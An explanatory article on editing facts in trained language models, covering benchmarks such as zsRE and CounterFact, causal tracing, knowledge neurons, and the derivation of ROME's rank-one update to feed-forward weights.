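# Editing facts and toxic behaviour in language models by changing feed-forward layers

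## What does it mean to edit a fact or a behaviour in a trained language model?

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a small part of a trained language model so that it gives a different answer about one fact, or stops producing one kind of output, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the model's weights, which are often billions of numbers, and an edit deliberately changes some of them.

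People usually edit a model to correct an error. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still names Theresa May as prime minister of the United Kingdom after Boris Johnson has taken over. Retraining would fix this, but it would be expensive, and somebody would first have to find and correct the outdated sentences in the training text. An editing method instead starts from one question and the answer the model should give.

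### The parts of the model that an edit changes

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similarly built blocks. Inside the stack each token has a vector, its hidden state, and every block adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward layer, which papers also call the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. In the equations of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, simplified here to a single token, a block turns the hidden state $h$ into a new one, $h'$, as follows:

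$$h' = h + a + m, \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k, \qquad k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h + a)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention, $m$ is the contribution of the feed-forward layer, $\gamma$ rescales the vector, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. $W_{fc}$ turns the incoming vector into a longer one, and $W_{proj}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. The vector $k$ that enters $W_{proj}$ is called the key, and the vector $m$ that comes out is called the value. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) If the key at the token "UK" leads to a value that favours "Theresa May", it may be possible to change $W_{proj}$ so that the same key leads to a value that favours "Boris Johnson".

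For this purpose, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May). In the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write an edit as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, where the subject and relation stay fixed and a new object $o^*$ replaces the old object $o$. A behaviour such as toxic language doesn't fit this form because it has no single object to replace. The person making the edit has to show the model examples of what to avoid or prefer, and the edit succeeds if the model produces harmful text less often across many prompts.

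The loss $L$ of an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so the loss is high while "Boris Johnson" is improbable. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Fine-tuning repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ is all the weights and $\alpha$ is the step size.

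The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{p'(c)}.$$

The divergence between the original model's distribution $p$ and the edited model's distribution $p'$ is zero only if the two agree on every possible answer $c$. For example, when asked which team Messi plays for, the original model might give Barcelona a probability of 0.9 and all other answers a combined 0.1. If the edited model gives Barcelona 0.5 and all other answers a combined 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Barcelona may still be the most likely single answer, so a count of right and wrong answers would not show the shift.

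### Four tests of an edit

Suppose an editor has changed a model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to Boris Johnson. Whether the edit is good depends on four properties, and Mitchell and colleagues give a question for each.

- *Reliability* is whether the edited model gives the new answer to the very prompt used for the edit: "Who is the prime minister of the UK?"
- *Generality* is whether it gives the new answer to rewordings: "Who is the UK PM?"
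- *Propagation* is whether it also changes its answers to facts that follow from the new one: "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?" Papers speak of ripple effects.
- *Locality*, or specificity, is whether answers that should not change stay the same: "What sports team does Messi play for?"

Terminology differs between papers. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) include preserving other facts in "reliability", call agreement across rewordings "consistency", and reserve "generality" for methods that work on models that were not prepared for editing.

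Locality means preserving the answers an edit was not meant to change, whether or not they were correct, so comparing accuracy before and after the edit can miss damage. For example, Mitchell and colleagues edited T5-small, a small question-answering model, to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico. When asked for the vice president, the model gave a wrong name before the edit and López Obrador, also wrong, afterwards. Its accuracy on that question was zero both times, even though the edit had changed an answer that should have stayed the same. De Cao and colleagues therefore report "retain accuracy", the share of other inputs on which the edited model still agrees with the original.

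### zsRE and CounterFact

The two most common test sets in published comparisons are zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a collection of questions about entities, which researchers adapted for editing by adding rewordings and unrelated questions. Many of the rewordings come from back-translation, in which a program translates a question into another language and back. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact as a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert into the model, which assigns that fact a low probability before the edit. The table gives one complete record from each set, as Meng and colleagues print them.

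| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Panzer 58 | Gazi University |
| Prompt for the edit | "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Old answer | none in the record | Ankara |
| New answer | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false) |
| Rewordings | "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" | "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in"; "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
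| Answers that should not change | "When did the wave hill walk off end" (16 August 1975) | Ten prompts on the headquarters of other bodies in Ankara: TRT Haber, Agricultural Bank (two prompts), TRT Avaz, AnadoluJet, National Intelligence Organization, MKE Ankaragücü, Turkish Red Crescent, Turkish Historical Society, Gençlerbirliği S.K. |
| Openings for free text | none | Ten, from three wordings: what surrounds the headquarters, which restaurants surround it, and how one gets there |

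The new answers in this version of zsRE are true, so a model may already give some of them. GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave 22.2% of them before any edit. Mitchell and colleagues use a version whose new answers only need to be plausible, such as Addis Ababa as the birthplace of the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin.

The larger difference is in locality. A question about the end of an Australian strike is unrelated to an edit about a Swiss tank, so only a very imprecise edit would change its answer. Meng and colleagues found that every method they tried on GPT-2 XL scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on these unrelated questions, against 24.2% for the unedited model. CounterFact instead takes its control prompts from neighbouring subjects that share the old object, because an edit is most likely to spill over to them.

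The two sets also score success differently. zsRE requires the new answer to be the model's top answer, while CounterFact requires only that it be more probable than the old one. An edited model can therefore pass CounterFact by ranking Glasgow above Ankara, even if it ranks a third city above both. Neither set contains direct questions about consequences, such as the one about the private citizen. CounterFact's prompts for free text come closest, since a model that places a university in Glasgow should also describe Glasgow restaurants around it.

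### Why fine-tuning on one example is not enough

The simplest way to edit would be to fine-tune on the single sentence that needs changing. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, measured how this affects the model's other facts. They took BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, and trained it on a large set of facts until it answered 50.50% of them correctly. They then changed 32 facts and fine-tuned only the last transformer block on the new versions. The model gave the new version for 82.50% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on the unchanged facts fell to 1.12%.

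Their remedy was constrained fine-tuning. Ideally one would minimise the loss on the new facts on condition that the loss on all other facts hardly rises, but checking that condition means running the model over all the other facts. Zhu and colleagues substituted a limit on the weights themselves:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in D_M} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_0\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

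$D_M$ holds the $m$ training sentences for the new facts, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The condition prevents any single weight from moving by more than $\delta$. Under this condition, again in the last block and with 32 facts, BERT-Base got 77.84% of the changed facts right and kept 43.40% accuracy on the rest. This is a large improvement, but the figures are somewhat flattering because Zhu and colleagues picked $\delta$ to maximise the average of these same two accuracies. The improvement also shrank as more facts were changed. With 512 changed facts, the best single block they list gave 72.85% accuracy on the changed facts and 21.06% on the others.

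De Cao and colleagues object to limiting how far the weights move, because such a limit ignores how the weights determine the outputs. A transformer is highly nonlinear, so a tiny change to the weights may alter the answers to many questions. Small changes can add up even within a single matrix. If every weight in $W_{proj}$ moves by at most $\delta$, each entry of the value can still move by $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the key, and a key has thousands of entries. Later blocks can then magnify the shift, and even a slight shift can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal probabilities. De Cao and colleagues instead limit the change in outputs, requiring the KL divergence between the original and the edited model, summed over other inputs, to stay below a margin.

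In tests on larger models, fine-tuning on one fact also changed answers about related subjects. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one feed-forward matrix of GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, on one CounterFact record at a time. The new object became more likely than the old one on every edit prompt and on 96.6% of rewordings. But the share of neighbouring prompts on which the correct object was still the more likely fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Limiting how much each weight could change raised that share to 78.6% but reduced success on rewordings to 47.9%. The trade-off was smaller in GPT-2 XL, which scored 87.9% on rewordings and 40.4% on neighbouring prompts without the limit, and 48.7% and 70.3% with it.

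Adding a penalty on the outputs didn't fix fine-tuning either. Mitchell and colleagues trained models to continue Wikipedia passages in a prescribed way, and added a KL term computed on other text. On GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), the penalty reduced the damage to unrelated text from a perplexity increase of 0.195 to 0.026 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text), but it also lowered edit success, averaged over the original prompt and its variants, from 0.55 to 0.40. On GPT-J, edit success fell from 0.80 to 0.36, with little reduction in the damage to unrelated text.

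Plain fine-tuning works well on some tests. On zsRE questions with T5-XXL, a model of 11 billion parameters, it reached a success of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the best method tested, and neither did measurable harm. It does worse on harder tests because the training example contains too little information. A single sentence about Boris Johnson doesn't specify that the answer for "the UK PM" should change too and that the answer for the prime minister of India should not, so a better method needs to get that information from another source.

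One early answer was to prepare the model in advance. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, trained networks on the sum

$$L_{base} + c_{edit}\,L_{edit} + c_{loc}\,L_{loc},$$

where $L_{base}$ is the ordinary task loss, $L_{edit}$ is positive if a few gradient steps fail to install a sample correction, and $L_{loc}$ is the KL divergence between the outputs before and after that correction. Training thus steers the weights towards values from which ordinary gradient steps make clean edits. On a German–English translation model, the average loss of quality from one edit fell from 0.76 to 0.35 points of BLEU, a standard translation score, at the same step size, and quality before any edit was unchanged (34.77 against 34.80). On a small image classifier the method made training about 2.5 times slower. The trouble is that somebody has to train the model itself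 this way, and Mitchell and colleagues found the memory demands prohibitive for very large language models.

### Where the new answer goes

Later methods differ in how they obtain the weight change, and some don't change the weights at all. An editor network, also called a hypernetwork, is an auxiliary network that learns from many sample edits to output weight changes for another model. The best-known early examples are KnowledgeEditor (De Cao et al.) and MEND (Mitchell et al.). Direct editing, often called locate-then-edit, calculates the new weights from the model's own activations, as ROME (Meng et al.) does for a single fact. Meng et al. report that a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds, while an editor network takes about a tenth of a second per edit after hours or days of training.

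Edits can also be stored outside the original weights, which Wang and colleagues call external memorization. The simplest form is a lookup table that overrides the model on listed inputs, but Sinitsin and colleagues dismiss it because it misses paraphrases. Mitchell and colleagues tried a version that compares hidden states and returns the stored answer if a new prompt is similar enough. Its success was above 0.99 on zsRE with BART-base, a model of 139 million parameters, but only 0.001 on continuing Wikipedia passages with distilGPT-2. It was also sensitive to the similarity threshold. Halving the threshold reduced success on zsRE to 0.70, and doubling it reduced accuracy on other questions by 22 percentage points.

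Editing an external store of facts does not change what the model's weights already contain. Zhu and colleagues edited FaE, a model that joins a BERT-style transformer to an explicit table of facts. When they changed only the table, the model gave the new answer for 46.88% of the changed facts, because the transformer's weights still favoured the old ones. When they also fine-tuned the weights outside the transformer, this rose to 75.00%, but accuracy on the unchanged facts fell by 3 percentage points.

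The models in these experiments are modest in size. Zhu and colleagues edited BERT, ALBERT and FaE, De Cao and colleagues edited BERT and BART, and Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-2. The largest model was T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, which Mitchell and colleagues edited along with GPT-Neo, GPT-J and smaller T5 models. Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers could use editing to patch models already in service, but they tested it only on research models. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method of large-scale training. These experiments do not show whether any developer maintains a deployed model this way.

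## Are facts stored in feed-forward layers?

Direct editing changes $W_{proj}$ on the assumption that this matrix stores the fact. This is partly right. In the models tested so far, feed-forward layers in the early and middle blocks play a large part in turning a subject's name into information about that subject. But recalling a fact also depends on attention, and usually on several layers together. An edit can even succeed at a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored.

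### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer has thousands of neurons, one for each entry of the key $k$. Let $x = \gamma(h + a)$ be the vector that enters the layer, $u_i$ the $i$-th row of $W_{fc}$, and $w_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{proj}$. The layer's output is then

$$m = \sum_i k_i\, w_i, \qquad k_i = \sigma(u_i \cdot x).$$

The activation $k_i$ is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $u_i$. The first matrix therefore matches patterns, and the second adds $w_i$ to the hidden state in proportion to the match. If $w_i$ points towards the vector that stands for "while" at the model's output, adding it makes "while" a more probable next token. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call $u_i$ a key and $w_i$ a value, so that each neuron is one entry in a memory. (Meng and colleagues use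 the two words for the whole vectors $k$ and $m$ instead.)

The formula holds whatever the layer has learned, so it doesn't show what the entries contain. To find out, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns of meaning, such as passages about television shows, were more common from layer 10 upwards.

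The evidence about the second matrix is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each $w_i$ into a ranking of possible next tokens, and checked whether the top token matched the one that came next in the passage that most activated the neuron. In the first ten layers it almost never did, though the conversion may not work in lower layers, which may represent tokens differently. In the upper layers the rate reached only 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but leaves most neurons without a recognisable prediction. Neurons also act in large groups. A typical passage activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token is not the top token of any single neuron.

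These results support describing a feed-forward layer as a memory of patterns, but they don't yet show that it stores facts. The patterns that Geva and colleagues list are types of context, such as military passages ending in "base", rather than statements about a particular subject.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts. They used BERT-base and 27,738 facts, each with several wordings, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron they computed a score,

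$$\mathrm{Attr}(k_i) = \bar{k}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{k}_i)}{\partial k_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\bar{k}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(z)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to $z$. The integral raises the activation from zero to normal and adds up the resulting changes in probability. As written, it equals $P(\bar{k}_i) - P(0)$, which is the probability lost by switching off that one neuron. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of a fact, in order to exclude those that respond only to a particular word or grammatical form.

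This left 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average number of neurons per fact lay between two and five, so the small number is not itself a discovery. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability, but this was partly to be expected because they had chosen neurons whose removal should do so. Text they collected from the web provides better evidence. The neurons for a fact had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the object, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject.

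In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that the same search also finds neurons for grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the second neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words before a noun, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun but more common before plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together.

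The effects were also too small to control what the model says. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between the correct and the incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on T5-XL and GPT-J in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. They think feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge, but the low success rates are a problem on any definition, because changing a handful of neurons should change the answer if those neurons hold the fact.

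### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. This method works with whole hidden states instead of single neurons, and runs the same prompt three times.

1. In the *clean* run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenter records every hidden state.
2. In the *corrupted* run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model has now lost much of the information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
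3. In the *restored* run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with its recorded clean version. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_r$ are the probabilities of the correct object $o$ in the three runs, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_r(o) - P_*(o).$$

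*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for a similar prompt about the Space Needle. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.5, that state would have an indirect effect of about 0.5.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. States in late layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. Restoring only the contribution of feed-forward layers at the last subject token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention at the same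 token.

They then tested whether the effect of restoring a hidden state depended on the feed-forward layers. They restored a state as before but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no such pattern. Early states therefore seem to matter because feed-forward layers in the middle of the model later process them.

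Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add vectors that carry the subject's properties. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

Tracing gives only indirect evidence about weights. It restores activations, and the state at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a large effect there shows that the information is present but not which weights supplied it. The figures for feed-forward layers and attention come from restoring a window of adjacent layers together, because one layer contributes too little to measure well. The average also hides variation. Niu and colleagues found that many individual facts do not show a clear early site and late site, and neither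 do their grammatical examples.

### How feed-forward layers and attention share the work

To use a fact about the Space Needle, the model has to move it from the subject's tokens to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They describe three steps.

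Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting that hidden state into a ranking of tokens and calculating what share of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. The measure captures loose associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, an Indonesian president, the top tokens included "Indonesia", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

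The last token of the prompt then collects information about the relation, such as "is owned by", and later about the subject. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention from the last token in a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45% in earlier layers, while blocking attention to the subject's tokens had its largest effect, a reduction of up to 60%, in later layers.

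Finally, attention picks out the requested attribute. In GPT-2 XL, the vector that attention added at the last token had the final answer as its top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention was not just passing on the most prominent attribute.

Attention weights also appear to store some of the associations. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the matrices of at least one head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. This test is approximate because it applies the matrices to the tokens' initial vectors, not to the hidden states that a head receives. If it is broadly right,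 an edit to $W_{proj}$ leaves part of the old association in place.

The balance between feed-forward and attention layers may differ in newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each. In GPT and LLaMA models, early feed-forward layers again had large effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention layers also had large effects. They conclude that Qwen models store facts more in attention than in feed-forward layers.

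Not all of their results support this. They also restored hidden states while holding one attention layer or one feed-forward layer at its corrupted values. For each type, they chose the layer where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Feed-forward layer held corrupted | Attention layer held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
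| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

By this test, feed-forward layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues reply that the test understates the importance of attention because information can flow around one blocked attention layer. When they instead zeroed five consecutive layers at the last subject token, early attention mattered a great deal in the Qwen-based models.

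That still doesn't show that attention stores the facts. Early attention also has to gather the parts of a name into its last token, which *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes as established by earlier work. If "Merkel" never receives information from "Angela", later feed-forward layers may fail to identify the person, wherever the facts about her are stored. Choe and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that one possibility is how subjects are split into tokens. The difference between model families isn't consistent either, because LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended mainly on early attention when they zeroed layers.

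Other recent work suggests that both feed-forward layers and attention can be involved. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, some of which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four, feed-forward layers contributed most to an early site at the last subject token. In Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model initialised from Qwen's weights, early attention also made a secondary contribution. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a related method and found that both feed-forward layers and attention were active at the early site in every language model it tested.

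### Does tracing show where to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers it identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced many of these facts to layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that Meng and colleagues' methods edit (layers 4 to 9).

For each fact, Hase and colleagues computed the tracing effect at a layer as a fraction of the probability lost to noise, taking the highest value over all tokens and restoring five feed-forward layers at a time. They then used ROME, which writes one new association into the $W_{proj}$ of one layer, at nine different layers in turn. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit, and $o^*$ is the new object, the rewrite score is

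$$\frac{p'(o^*) - p(o^*)}{1 - p(o^*)},$$

which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer and 0 if the edit changed nothing.

At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits to that layer worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

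ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left too little variation for tracing to predict which edits would do better. But the result held up when Hase and colleagues scored edits on rewordings and on neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or the zsRE questions. It also held for constrained fine-tuning and for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

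They also tried erasing facts, which should require finding them even though replacing them may not, and strengthening facts, which perhaps should too. Neither worked noticeably better where tracing located the fact. Tracing was most closely related to editing success in fact forcing, a task they designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

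This is strong evidence against using tracing to choose which layer to edit for an individual fact. It also weakens Meng and colleagues' argument that ROME's success supports the view that middle feed-forward layers store facts. If ROME works almost equally well at layers where tracing does not find the fact, its success at one layer is little evidence of what that layer contained before the edit.

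Hase and colleagues accept the broader finding from tracing that early and middle feed-forward layers play a role at the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where information is present during a run, while editing depends on where a change can best alter the output. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

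### Why an edit can work at another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit at one layer might then override what the others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, although ROME also succeeded at layers far from the middle. But Hase and colleagues also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters.

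Hochman and colleagues looked for the layers needed to recall facts in two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact facts for each. For example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They first found the earliest layer after which the hidden states of "Angela Merkel" could be frozen without changing the answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen. They then searched for a small set of layers that was sufficient for recall. The subject's hidden state passed only through the chosen layers, and every skipped layer received the states from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", the skipped layers were not needed for this fact.

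For the great majority of facts, no single layer was enough. The sets contained 5.91 layers on average in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as one. They skipped at least one layer in 78.6% of cases in Qwen but only 33.1% in LLaMA, where recall mostly ran through consecutive layers. By this evidence, a fact depends on a circuit of several layers, where a circuit is a group of components that jointly produce a behaviour. However, the method treats each block as a unit, so it can't separate the contribution of feed-forward layers from that of attention.

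When Hochman and colleagues continued the search into later layers, they found a different set that also produced the right answer for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These sets were longer and ended much deeper, on average at layer 13.9 in LLaMA and layer 18.1 in Qwen. They may explain why editing and tracing results conflict. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step that the answer depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there. This explanation is still a proposal because Hochman and colleagues did not edit the models. They also caution that the alternative sets may be remnants of training that the model doesn't use in a normal run.

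Others blame the tracing method. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) argues that causal tracing focuses too much on a fact's subject and neglects the rest of the fact, and proposes locating individual neurons instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the result can depend on the prompt's wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but an unstable measurement could not predict edit success well even if each fact did have a fixed location. Niu and colleagues accept the evidence against tracing but reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help in changing it. They argue that editing methods have failed to use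 that understanding because they change only feed-forward layers, not attention.

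## How is one fact written directly into a feed-forward layer?

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes the matrix $W_{proj}$ in a single feed-forward layer so that one subject leads to one new answer. Suppose we want a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Meng and colleagues first find the key $k_*$ that enters $W_{proj}$ when the model processes the words "Space Needle". They then look for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer returned it. Finally, they use linear algebra to calculate a new matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ and changes the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

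### The second matrix as a memory

Let $W$ stand for $W_{proj}$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer receives in ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ the values it should return for them. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear memory of these pairs. They assume that training has made it the best least-squares fit, meaning the matrix with the smallest total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

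$$W K K^T = V K^T.$$

To insert a new pair, they look for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves the same problem under one extra condition:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

If the vector $\Lambda$ holds the Lagrange multipliers for the condition, the solution satisfies $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation removes $VK^T$. With $C = KK^T$, this leaves

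$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

The condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. If there is no gap, the weights don't change. The change to the weights is the outer product of $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}k_*$, so it is a rank-one update.

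The formula doesn't depend on the assumption about training, which is doubtful because nobody trains a feed-forward layer to minimise this particular error. Minimising the change in the layer's ordinary outputs, $\|(\hat{W} - W)K\|^2$, under the same condition gives the same $\hat{W}$. So of all the matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, ROME uses the one that changes the layer's outputs on ordinary text the least. But this change is a total over many keys, so minimising it doesn't guarantee that any particular fact is preserved.

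### Why the formula contains C

The matrix $C$ adds up $kk^T$ over the ordinary keys, so it records how often and how strongly those keys point in each direction. Its effect shows in what the edit does to some other key $k$:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The edit changes every output by a multiple of the same vector, the new value for $k_*$ minus the old one. The fraction on the right is that multiple, and it equals 1 for $k_*$ itself. Dividing by $C$ makes the fraction smaller for keys that lie in common directions.

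For example, suppose a layer's keys have only two entries. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key initially returns itself, and let $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so that the first entry is much more active in ordinary text than the second. The edit should make $k_* = (1, 1)$ return $v_* = (1, 3)$.

1. $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1)$.
2. The denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$.
3. The gap is $(1, 3) - (1, 1) = (0, 2)$, so $\Lambda = (0,\ 1.6)$.
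4. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, as required. The common key $(1, 0)$ used to return $(1, 0)$ and now returns $(1, 0.4)$, a shift of 0.4. If $C$ were the identity, the shift would be 1. However, the output for the rarer key $(0, 1)$ now shifts by 1.6 instead of 1. The formula moves the unwanted change toward key directions that are rare in ordinary text.

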